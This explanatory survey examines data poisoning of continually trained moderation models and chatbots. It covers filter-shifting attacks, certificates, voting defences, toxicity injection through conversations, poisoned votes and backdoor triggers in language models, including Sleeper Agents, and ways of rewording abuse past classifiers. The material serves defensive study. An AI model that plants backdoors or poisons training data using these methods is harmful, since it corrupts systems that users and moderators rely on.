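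The best threshold usually admitted 70% or 90% of the honest examples in the stream. A tighter threshold discarded too much of what the model needed to learn, and a looser one let poison work quickly. The resulting false positive rates, 30% and 10%, are high for a platform. On the platform with 999,000 honest posts a day, even the 90% setting would discard 99,900 of them, ten times as many as the detector with a 1% false positive rate.

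The attackers in these tests all aimed to do general damage. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on one chosen input, clean-label poison and backdoors to future work, so the slab filter's good results aren't evidence that it stops those attacks.

### Why text is a bad case

Wang and colleagues prove two lemmas about how poison competes with honest examples that arrive at the same time. Both lemmas assume a norm filter with R = 1, a learning rate of 1, and an attacker who adds one example for every ten honest ones.

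The first lemma concerns a task with a single feature, which is either 1 or −1 and always matches the label. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. If the model is correct, one poisoned example can lower the weight to −0.5 at worst, and one honest example can then make it positive again. Each poisoned example therefore causes an error on at most one honest example.

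The second task has 10,000 features, and each honest example involves only one of them. The attacker spreads each poisoned example over 1,000 features, which gives him a more than 99% chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. A poisoned example has length 1, the same as an honest one, so the norm filter cannot separate them. But each poisoned example lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, while ten honest examples together raise it by at most 5.2, so most of the weights soon have the wrong sign.

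Text often resembles the second task. If each feature is a word, an honest post uses a few dozen of many thousands, and weeks may pass before another honest post contains a given rare word. An attacker can write one long post that contains hundreds of rare words. The lemma somewhat exaggerates the danger because it assumes that the attacker reads the model's current weights before composing each example and that the learning rate is large.

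The experiments only partly support this. The film reviews were the easiest task to attack, and when filters were weak, the attacker caused more errors than the number of examples added. But the reviews had 100 features and the images had 784, so the number of features alone cannot explain why the reviews were easier to attack. The researchers attribute the difference to the images' regular structure, since every object is centred and of similar size. Representing posts with fewer features may therefore not protect a model from poisoning.

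### Filters that follow the data

A fixed filter goes out of date, so an engineer may want to centre it on recent data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses what an attacker can do to the simplest filter of this kind. The filter admits anything within a fixed distance of a running average and updates that average with whatever it admits.

Take a single number, such as a score for how heated a post is. Honest scores average 0 and range from −3 to 3, the filter's half-width is 3, and a share e = 10% of the stream is poisoned. If the filter stays centred on 0, the attacker can do no better than submit 3 every time. The average then settles at

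0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3

or 3e. If the filter moves with the average, he can always submit the current average plus 3. Call the final shift s. As long as every honest score still passes, the average stops moving when

s = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (s + 3)

which gives s = 3e/(1 − e), or about 0.33. Kloft and Laskov prove this limit for any number of dimensions, on the assumption that the filter never rejects an honest point. They call the assumption artificial, and it hides most of the danger.

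Once the filter has moved to 0.33, it rejects honest scores below −2.67. The remaining honest scores have a higher average, which pulls the filter further the same way. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly from −3 to 3. At a shift of s, a share (6 − s)/6 of them still passes, and on average they lie s/2 below the filter's centre. The attacker's pull and the honest pull balance when

0.1 × 3 = 0.9 × s(6 − s)/12

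so s is about 0.76, more than twice the earlier figure. With more than 20% of the stream poisoned, the honest pull is never strong enough, and the filter moves on until it has left the honest posts behind. A fixed filter would limit the shift at 20% to 0.6.

Every poisoned score falls within the filter's limits when it arrives, so no example has to look suspicious. The average can also move slowly. If each admitted score moves the average a thousandth of the way towards that score, and all honest scores pass, the average covers half of its final shift in about 770 arrivals, about 77 of them poisoned. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied the poisoning of a detector that learns normal network traffic, much as detectors in industrial plants learn normal sensor readings, and developed a defence against it.

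Rejections of honest users on the side the filter is moving away from are a warning sign of an attack. In the example, the filter rejects no honest scores at first and about 13% of them by the time the shift reaches 0.76. Kloft and Laskov also analyse a rule that stops the updates when the false positive rate exceeds a cap, and report that it sharply limits what the attacker can gain. A platform would need people to check a sample of rejected posts, because a rising rejection rate could also mean the filter is correctly catching more poison.

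Keeping all past data is another defence. Suppose a learner starts with 1,000 honest points and an attacker controls every new one. If the learner averages over all its data, moving the average by three filter radii takes about 19,100 poisoned points, and five radii takes about 147,400. With a window fixed at 1,000 points, the same shifts take 3,000 and 5,000. However, changes in honest data also have just as little effect on the average, so the filter stops following drift. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a learner that makes room for each new point by dropping its nearest neighbour, which should preserve variety. The average still moved steadily, and with many dimensions it moved faster than under the simpler rules.

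Keeping old data helps only if the early data are clean. Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners whose learning rate falls quickly were more vulnerable to poison, which seems to contradict the result about keeping all past data. The likely explanation is that their attacker could alter any example in the stream, including the early ones, which had a large effect because the learning rate was still high.

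### A limit that applies to every method

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) analyze poisoning meant to make a model get one chosen case wrong. Their opening example is a business that plants fake likes, shares and comments on a social network to make its content more visible to particular users. They assume the attacker sees the training examples and the chosen case, and can then change a share e of the examples.

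The achievable error depends on e, the fraction of examples poisoned, and on the flexibility of the model type. Theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that models of the type could label in every possible way. Hanneke and colleagues had earlier shown that if some model of the type makes no mistakes on honest data, the best achievable error is proportional to d × e. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that without this assumption, poisoning adds an error of about the square root of d × e, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and one poisoned example in 10,000, d × e is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures show only the scale, but noisy labels make targeted poisoning much more powerful.

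The square root comes from posts on which honest people disagree. Suppose a platform must predict the label for one kind of joke, and e is 1%. A good model should nearly always answer "toxic" if 60% of honest labels are "toxic", and nearly always answer "harmless" if only 40% are. As that share rises from 40% to 60%, the model's chance of answering "toxic" rises from near 0% to near 100%, or about 5 points for each point of increase in the share. An attacker can move the apparent share by one point either way. Somewhere between 40% and 60%, that two-point span must change the model's chance of answering correctly by about 10 points.

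A platform that follows the majority can do far worse. If opinion is evenly split and there are 10,000 labels, the count for "toxic" falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. An attacker who changes 100 labels can then decide the outcome. Hanneke and colleagues proved in general that attackers can make learners that don't use randomness almost certain to err on such cases. The learner that achieves the square-root limit picks its classifier at random, favouring those with fewer training errors. A platform using it could remove one post and keep an identical one, which would be hard to explain to the user whose post was removed.

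The limit also applies to filters, since filtering followed by training is itself a learning method. More data doesn't remove the limit if the poisoned share stays the same. But this is a worst-case result, which assumes the least favourable distribution of posts and an attacker who can alter other people's examples after reading them, whereas ordinary users can only add their own.

### Certificates against an attacker who reacts

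A certificate is a proof that poisoning within stated limits can do no more than a stated amount of damage. Most certificates assume that the attacker prepares all his poisoned data before training starts, but on a live platform he can watch which posts disappear and adjust what he posts next.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give what they believe is the first general certificate against an attacker who reacts to the model as it learns. The certificate bounds the harm the attacker can cause per step in the long run. It assumes that each incoming example is poisoned with probability e, and that the attacker knows the model's current parameters and whole history and can choose any poisoned example from an allowed set.

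The method bounds the average harm an attacker can cause over a long run. It uses a function λ that assigns a number to each possible state of the model. For every state and every allowed poisoned example, it adds the current harm to the expected change in λ. The largest of these sums is an upper limit on the average harm, whatever strategy the attacker follows, because the changes in λ cancel out over a long run. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, and a good choice gives a tight one.

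The running average with a fixed filter shows how this works. Let the harm be the average's distance θ above 0, let each new value z change the average by η(z − θ), and let λ(θ) = θ/η. Honest values average 0, so if the attacker sends z, the expected change in λ is e × z − θ. Adding the harm θ leaves e × z, which is at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This matches the earlier figure but now holds for every strategy, including ones that respond to each move of the average.

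For a harder model, the certificate requires finding the worst case over all possible parameters, which usually takes far too much computation. Bose and colleagues solve this problem for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also use the certificate to choose safer training settings, which for the classifiers are the learning rate and a penalty that keeps the weights small.

They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned, and three kinds of attack always did less damage than the certificate allowed. They then trained a linear model to predict how helpful people had rated chatbot answers, using text features from BERT. This second experiment is the closest to a platform that learns from user ratings, although the model is much simpler than those companies use to tune chatbots.

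*Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a ServiceNow company article on the same research, says that its applications extend far beyond estimating an average, and names fraud detection, document topics and reward models. That claim is fair for linear classifiers, but the researchers leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work. A platform would also need to know the maximum share of poisoned data and what honest data look like, which is much of what it is trying to find out.

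### Voting among separate models

Voting gives a certificate for almost any type of model. The platform splits its training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies every post by a vote of the models' predictions. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

Suppose 21 models vote on a post, 15 for "harmless" and 6 for "toxic". In the worst case, every model that the poison reaches changes its vote from "harmless" to "toxic". If the poison reaches four models, the vote becomes 11 to 10 and the result stands, however many poisoned examples each of the four received. If it reaches five, the vote can become 10 to 11. When the vote is 11 to 10 before any poisoning, a single poisoned model can reverse it, and such close votes are likely on posts that honest people disagree about.

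This works against someone with a few accounts. If the platform assigns each account to one part at random, a person with 50 accounts will reach about 19 of the 21 models. Those posts may still be too few to change the models' votes, but the certificate no longer provides any guarantee.

An attacker can easily create accounts and posts but cannot backdate them, so Wang and Feizi (2023) split the data by date in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. They train one model per month and let the most recent models vote. If each model learns from a single month, a four-month attack reaches four models. At worst, this narrows a 15 to 6 vote to 11 to 10, so the result holds even if every post in those months was poisoned. If each model learns from three months of data, a two-month attack is enough to reach four models.

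Wang and Feizi tested the method by having models sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 sections. With 24 monthly models voting, they could guarantee correct answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks lasting up to six to nine months. The guarantee covers only headlines that the vote already gets right. A single model trained on the latest month got 54% right, and they report that voting lowered overall accuracy only slightly. Voting also requires little extra training, because the platform trains only one new model a month and keeps the old ones.

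The method assumes that attackers cannot backdate their examples. A platform knows when its users posted, so it can check this better than a company that collects text from other people's websites. But users can edit old posts, and anyone can report an old post today. The platform must therefore leave its old models unchanged or keep the data exactly as first collected. The guarantee suits intermittent campaigns but weakens against constant spammers, because after a year their posts are in the training data of a dozen models. Bose and colleagues add that the attacker in Wang and Feizi's analysis does not react to the model as it learns.

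Both ways of splitting reduce accuracy. With 21 equal parts, each model learns from less than 5% of the data, which may contain almost nothing about a rare topic or a small language. Splitting by date also gives a vote to models trained on older data. Wang and Feizi trained single models on different lengths of history and found that the effect of including older data varied by topic. For world news, accuracy fell from 59% with the latest month alone to 26% with the latest twelve months. For travel, it rose from 52% to 62%, because having more examples mattered more than having only recent ones.

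Majority voting also delays the response to genuine changes in language. If 24 monthly models all classify a word as harmless and people start using it as a slur today, 13 months will pass before most of the models have learned from the new use. With only six models, the delay would fall to four months, but an attacker would also need only four months to change the result.

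## Experiments that poison models while they keep learning

Most proofs about online learning cover linear classifiers. Experimenters can attack larger models, including chatbots, but they must decide what the attacker controls. Some of the most alarming results come from experiments that give the attacker powers a social media user does not have.

### Attacks on the update loop

Siciliano and colleagues tried to make an online fake-news detector reject one true article, the target. They used synthetic numbers between 0 and 1 in place of articles, and the correct label depended only on whether a number was above or below 0.5. They tested two logistic regression detectors, a linear one and a more flexible quadratic one that also used the square of each number. The attacker chose both the poisoned numbers and their labels.

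One attack added examples that the model had classified with great confidence, but gave them the wrong label. This was the more efficient way to make the linear model misclassify the target. The quadratic model was flexible enough to fit the false labels and still classify the target correctly. The other attack added copies of the target with the wrong label. It fooled both models, but affected the quadratic one more because of that same flexibility.

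On a platform, the second attack would mean reposting a true article and getting the copies labelled false. Trained fact-checkers would probably refuse to label them that way, but a system that uses user reports as labels might end up with the false labels. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they are not a reliable basis for estimating how many posts it would take to fool a real detector.

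A more elaborate attack exploits the order in which data arrive. Ordinary poison in a stream lowers accuracy a little at each update, so an engineer who watches the accuracy can intervene. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker first feeds in batches that leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the model sensitive to one later batch, which can consist entirely of honest data.

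The reason lies in the gradients. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the new batch and v for the gradient of the loss on test examples. One update with learning rate η changes the test loss by roughly

−η (v·g)

Normally v·g is positive, because updates that help with new data also lower the loss on the test examples. The preparatory batches move the weights to a point where v·g is negative for the chosen batch. Learning from that batch then makes the model worse at everything else.

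Pang and colleagues tested poisoning during continued learning on images, not social media text. In their best-known result, a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on 20,000 honest batches of small photographs and then 1,000 preparatory batches, after which a single update cut its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. However, this test simulated federated learning, in which users' devices calculate changes to the model and send them to a central server. The attacker altered those changes directly, which nobody can do by writing posts.

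In the simulated online-learning tests, where the attacker altered images, a single update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points. In one test with only 10% of the images altered, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.1%. Without preparation, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, so preparation made the attack several times stronger. The preparation itself usually lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points beforehand, a drop that an engineer might notice but could easily attribute to drift.

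Even these smaller figures come from experiments with a powerful attacker, who knew the model's current state and could make tiny changes to images that were arriving anyway. A social media user cannot rewrite other people's posts, and replacing a word is much more noticeable than slightly changing the colour of a pixel.

Pang and colleagues also tried four anomaly detectors, which score how unusual an example looks compared with stored honest ones. The preparatory images scored as less unusual than ordinary poisoned images. The researchers plotted these scores but did not report what share of poisoned images each detector would catch or what share of honest images it would flag.

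Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, had mixed results. In the federated tests on photographs, accuracy under a loose cap stayed at 70% or more against ordinary poison but fell to between 21% and 34% against the accumulative attack. With a cap a hundred times tighter, accuracy stayed between 77% and 83%. Tight caps also slow learning from clean data, however, which is a serious drawback for a platform that updates its model to stay current. In a test on handwritten digits, where Pang and colleagues measured the cap differently, accuracy still fell from about 98% to 51% under the tightest cap. Other researchers later designed Memorization Discrepancy, a defence against the accumulative attack that compares successive versions of the model.

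### Poisoning a chatbot through conversation and votes

The Tay incident did not settle whether users could make a chatbot toxic by talking to it. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested this under controlled conditions in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They retrained DD-BART, a small model built for the study, and a 400-million-parameter version of the original BlenderBot on the bots' own conversations. The retraining used only the users' replies, a sensible precaution to keep the bots from learning from their own mistakes, but this also turns whatever a hostile user types into an example of how to answer.

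Weeks and colleagues simulated all the users, using other chatbots as the honest ones and automated agents as the hostile ones. They generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each chatbot they tested. The attacker could write only its own side of a conversation, and the poisoning level was the share of conversations with at least one toxic remark from the attacker. The table shows how often the retrained bots gave toxic replies when the attacker's remarks came from a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments.

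| Poisoned conversations | DD-BART, replying to harmless remarks | BlenderBot, replying to harmless remarks | DD-BART, replying to toxic remarks | BlenderBot, replying to toxic remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 9.58% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% | 37.80% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 40.06% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, a polite user would hardly notice a difference, but a rude one would get far more abuse, which everyone else in a public thread would also see. The attack worked much better when the remarks fitted the conversation. At 30%, random abusive tweets made DD-BART reply with abuse to only 1.5% of harmless remarks, compared with the 22% in the table for remarks that fitted. BlenderBot was harder to corrupt, and the researchers suspect that its earlier training on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy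 helped.

They also planted backdoors. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of harmless remarks containing the trigger word and about 1% of those without it. BlenderBot resisted the same attack almost completely, but when the attacker's abuse was more repetitive, it gave toxic replies to 71% of remarks containing the trigger at 10% poisoning and 99.5% at 30%. Removing near-duplicates might catch such repetition.

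A coordinated group might produce ten percent of conversations on a small or new service, but that is an enormous share of a popular one. Weeks and colleagues did not model user accounts, so they could not test per-user limits or fake-account detection. Their results make it credible that Tay could have learned abuse from its users but don't establish that it did.

The obvious defence is to remove toxic exchanges before retraining. At 30% poisoning, filtering with a toxicity classifier cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to toxic remarks from 60.5% to 5.9%, and to harmless remarks from 22% to zero. But the same classifier also measured the result, so any abuse it failed to recognise would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results. Filtering with Perspective API reduced the rate for toxic remarks to 10.9%, but only after the researchers lowered the threshold. At the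 recommended setting, it caught just 17.3% of the toxic text.

An adaptive attacker did much better by rewording his abuse to fool a publicly available classifier, without access to the defender's. DD-BART then replied with abuse to 36.7% of toxic remarks despite the researchers' own filter, and to 31.0% despite Perspective. Filtering the bot's replies as well as its training data reduced the rate to 18.2%. But rewording got few of the remarks used in the BlenderBot backdoor past the researchers' filter, and that backdoor then worked only 2.8% of the time.

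Some toxic replies contain no abusive language. *Optimus* (2025) proposes a defence for chatbots during fine-tuning, and its tests include replies that merely agree with a toxic remark. A filter that scores each message separately could easily pass a reply such as "Yes, exactly".

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with less control, who can only ask the model questions and vote on its answers. The model therefore writes every answer that enters the training data. The attacker words his questions so that the model sometimes gives the false answer he wants, and votes for that answer when it does. When the company retrains the model on all users' votes, everyone gets the altered version.

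The main tests used Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and a training method called KTO, which learns from separate likes and dislikes. Of 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ratings. The attack promoted false claims, such as that an invented animal called the wag was real. Given a choice between a true and a false statement about such inventions, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial headlines, the share rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the attack.

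About 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect on the financial headlines. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 honest examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, and that honest votes on other subjects do little to counteract them.

These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the model was much harder to change when it had to write its own answer. When asked open-ended questions about the false facts, it kept to what it had known before, even when 40% of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Computer code was a worrying exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs switched off a check on a website's identity, as the attacker wanted.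 Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, which are too low to justify their description of the effects as comparable to KTO's. The gap suggests that a company's choice of training method could matter a great deal.

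A hundred votes is not many, but it is more than a quarter of the roughly 370 likes in the early figures for the largest BlenderBot 3. If a company used at most five votes from each account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100, which would inconvenience but hardly stop the spam groups that attacked Gmail. Commercial companies may filter votes in ways that Hillel and colleagues could not test.

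### Why a count can matter more than a share

If poison works only when it makes up a certain share of the data, a large platform is safer than a small one. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of a million and 100,000 in a set of 100 million. If a fixed number of examples is enough, the larger platform loses this protection, and its size may even help the attacker, because the poisoned examples are harder to find among more data.

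In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

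The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers judged success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicated noticeable damage, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

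Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, with a backdoor that made it answer in German. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. These models are old now, but the comparison across dataset sizes is still useful.

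The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the German test with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A platform could make poisoning harder by lowering the learning rate, but its model would also need more honest examples to learn a new slur.

Clean data probably did so little because almost none of it contained the trigger. A million ordinary posts do not teach a model that a strange phrase is harmless if the phrase never appears in them. The proof about models with 10,000 features relied on the same weakness, since honest examples on one subject did not repair damage on another. Hillel and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because few honest users voted on the attacker's false headlines.

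The poisoned share of the training data should matter more when honest examples contradict the poison. To make a toxicity classifier misjudge a common word, an attacker has to compete with everyone who uses it normally. Weeks and colleagues had to poison a large share of conversations to make a chatbot abusive in general, but they did not vary the total amount of data, so they could not tell whether the number of poisoned conversations or their share mattered. Platforms therefore have most reason to worry about small campaigns that target rare phrases, minor communities or new names.

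If the number of poisoned posts stays fixed as the dataset grows, a detector's precision falls. With 250 poisoned posts in a million, the detector from the earlier example, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would have a precision of only 2.3%.

But the same detector would probably stop this attack, because it would let through only 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed. To get 250 past it, the attacker would have to submit about 5,000. An imperfect filter can therefore be very useful if the platform does nothing to flagged posts except leave them out of training. This depends on recall staying at 95%, which is doubtful given the rewording attack on Weeks and colleagues' filters.

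The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from one kind of backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, and more complex behaviour may take more examples. Souly and colleagues trained no model above 13 billion parameters from scratch. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, which is far longer than a typical social media post, and they did not test whether 250 short posts would work. They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them collected and past duplicate removal and filtering.

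### Whether later training removes a backdoor

If a platform keeps training its model, honest data may gradually weaken the effect of the poison. Souly and colleagues found some support for this. They poisoned Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier training. The researchers made only three such comparisons and do not claim to know why the rate varied.

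Clean training can also make a weakened backdoor harder to find. In another test on Pythia, the poisoned model at first sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. During clean training, these mistaken switches soon almost disappeared, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. An engineer trying random phrases would then have had less chance of finding the backdoor.

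In the fine-tuning tests on Llama, clean data eventually worked much better against the backdoor. When all the poison came first, the backdoor had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples. A platform with plenty of trustworthy examples could use this defense, but a platform that gets its labels from its users may not know which examples are clean.

Correcting the bad behaviour directly took much less data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, which taught the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted. About 100 examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. The examples did not need to include the trigger, but the researchers knew what the backdoor made the model do, which a platform that has not noticed an attack would have to guess.

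Studies differ on whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues report that Yiming Zhang, Rando and others found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors planted in early training survived fine-tuning, while backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors during fine-tuning instead, and found that those in larger models were more likely to survive safety training. Souly and colleagues did not put the models they trained from scratch through realistic safety training, so they have not shown that 250 documents could compromise a finished chatbot.

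The platform's update method may determine whether a backdoor lasts. If the platform trains the existing model only on new posts, a backdoor can fade once the attacker stops. If it keeps old posts in the training pool, as in the loop that Siciliano and colleagues describe, each update trains the model on the same poison again, and the backdoor may never fade. An attacker who is still active can also reinforce a fading backdoor, perhaps with fewer posts than the first attack needed.

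### Damage without an attacker

Ordinary popular posts can also harm a model. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), a pilot study on Twitter/X data, continued training language models on two kinds of junk: short posts that had attracted a lot of engagement, and sensational or otherwise poor-quality writing. The models became worse at reasoning and at handling long texts, followed ethical norms less well, and showed more undesirable personality traits.

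Posts do not count as poisoning if the people who wrote them were writing for other people and not trying to change a model. The platform's recommender may have helped such posts spread. Provenance checks would find nothing wrong with them, since the accounts and the engagement could all be genuine.

The study suggests screening posts by engagement before continued training. A platform could do this with little extra work because it already has the engagement figures, but an attacker can manipulate those figures. Bursztein saw attackers add fake likes to innocent people's posts, which under this rule could push honest posts out of the training data. Poison that attracted little attention would still get through.

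When a model gets worse after an update, engineers may find no attacker. If the model got worse by learning from a month of popular posts, banning suspicious accounts would not repair it.

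## Why poisoned text is hard to spot, and how text filters perform

Poisoned posts on a social network are hard to filter out because they often look like honest ones, and engineers have no good way to measure how different two pieces of text are.

An image is a grid of numbers, so engineers can measure the distance between two images by adding up the differences between their pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel slightly, the total stays small and people see the same picture. In text, an attacker must replace a whole word or leave it alone, and the number of replaced words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

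For *Call me sexist, but* (2020), researchers paid crowdworkers to make sexist tweets non-sexist with as few changes as possible. For example, "Women are usually not as smart as men" stops being sexist after deleting "not" or changing "smart" to "tall". Annotators judged only 2.3% of the rewritten tweets still sexist. A filter that compares posts by shared words would treat each original and its rewrite as nearly identical, although a classifier should give them opposite labels.

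Honest posts can also look stranger than poison. People coin words, misspell them for effect and post fragments of two or three words. Irony can make a correct label look wrong, since "what a genius" is often an insult. Some communities have their own vocabulary. *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (2023) studies the one used by incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners and often blame women for it. It notes that datasets collected from Twitter and YouTube may miss this vocabulary, and that trained annotators are more likely than crowdworkers to understand such jargon. A detector trained on general text might flag nearly everything on such a forum.

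### Poison made from existing comments

Poisoned text does not need to contain anything unusual. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, studied an attacker who wants a classifier to miss one misogynistic comment. Without using trigger phrases, they searched the classifier's training data for "opponents", comments that push the prediction for the target in the wrong direction, and added them to the training set again, unchanged or paraphrased. These opponents would presumably include comments labelled harmless that the model treats as similar to the target.

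In tests on two datasets, a small fraction of added comments could change the target's classification, while predictions for other comments stayed almost the same. The attack also transferred from one model to another.

A detector that checks whether a comment resembles normal training data is unlikely to reject these comments, because they came from the training data. Removing exact duplicates, as Loureiro and colleagues did with their tweets, would stop unchanged copies but not good paraphrases. The attacker does need to know something about the classifier's training data, which outsiders rarely do, but the transfer between models suggests that a substitute model trained on public comments might be enough.

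### Fluency scores

Early backdoor attacks on text usually inserted a meaningless word or an unrelated sentence as the trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a detector on the assumption that such an insertion makes text less fluent. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words improbable. Their software calculates the perplexity of the whole text, p₀. It then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ. The suspicion score of word i is

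fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means the text reads much better without the word. The software deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

A simplified example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a language model gives every ordinary word a probability of 1 in 50, whatever the words around it. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, so a post made only of ordinary words has a perplexity of 50. A ten-word post with nine ordinary words and a trigger that has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 has a perplexity of

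(50⁹ × 1,000,000)^(1/10) ≈ 135

The table compares this post with two others of the same length, using a threshold of 50.

| Post | Perplexity | Perplexity without its oddest word | Highest suspicion score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, with a meaningless word as the trigger | 135 | 50 | 85 | ONION removes the trigger |
| Poisoned, with a natural sentence as the trigger | 50 | 50 | 0 | The trigger stays |
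| Honest, with a new slang word (1 in 2,000,000) | 144 | 50 | 94 | ONION removes the slang word |

No threshold removes the meaningless trigger and keeps the slang word, because the slang word scores higher. Short posts make the problem worse because they have fewer ordinary words to balance the slang. In an honest three-word post, the same slang word would score about 1,660.

Qi and colleagues' software, ONION, also gave nearly the same score to the trigger "mb" in one real film review (86.88) and the word "soccer" in an unpoisoned one (86.90). In a detailed test, ONION removed 76% of the triggers, but 44% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were not triggers. The backdoor still worked 18% of the time when ONION removed the trigger, and it always worked when ONION missed the trigger.

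The non-trigger words that ONION removed were mostly rare, and removing them hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. A film review usually contains other signs of whether the writer liked the film. On a social network, the rare word may be a newly coined slur. If ONION removes it, a toxicity classifier may have no other evidence that the post is toxic.

Qi and colleagues also tested tweets labelled for offensive language. Before ONION cleaned the tweets, both rare-word triggers and an inserted sentence fooled a BERT classifier every time. After cleaning, the rare words still worked about 53% of the time and the sentence about 59%. The researchers acknowledged that ONION would struggle with triggers that fit their context, or with attacks that replace words or change the grammar without inserting anything.

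*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) later confirmed this by retesting ONION against several backdoors, including one triggered by an emotional writing style. After cleaning, the emotional-style backdoor still worked in at least 98% of cases on news articles and every time on a set of short questions. Another attack's success rate fell to between 2% and 50% on the questions, depending on the model, so ONION still has some use against clumsier poison. But it may do harm when the planted text is fluent, as in Zhang and colleagues' Reddit experiment.

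ONION cleans each post that a trained model is about to classify, but it also leaves the training data unchanged, so the backdoor remains in the model and works whenever a trigger gets through. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a version that uses the change in perplexity to score a whole example, and a platform could apply such a score before training. An older method called BKI does filter training data. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) explains that BKI searches for keywords that have a big effect on the model's internal state and removes every training example that contains them. In Qi and colleagues' comparison on film reviews, BKI lowered the attack success rate by 16 points on average and ONION lowered it by 44.

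### Clusters, losses and neighbours

Even when poisoned text looks normal, the model may respond to it abnormally. A model represents each example internally as a list of numbers, from which it computes its answer. CUBE, a detector introduced in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), groups training examples with similar representations and removes the outliers. The method relies on the assumption that a model that has learned a trigger represents all the triggered examples similarly, so they form a separate group from clean examples with the same label.

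CUBE can be used without knowing the trigger, and the paper that introduced it found that it removed poisoned examples effectively. But posts in a minority dialect or about a new subject can also form small groups. On a question-and-answer dataset, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) found that CUBE put many clean examples in the wrong group. The examples were on average closer to another group than to their own. The paper's own filter, GraCeFul, separated the same data more clearly.

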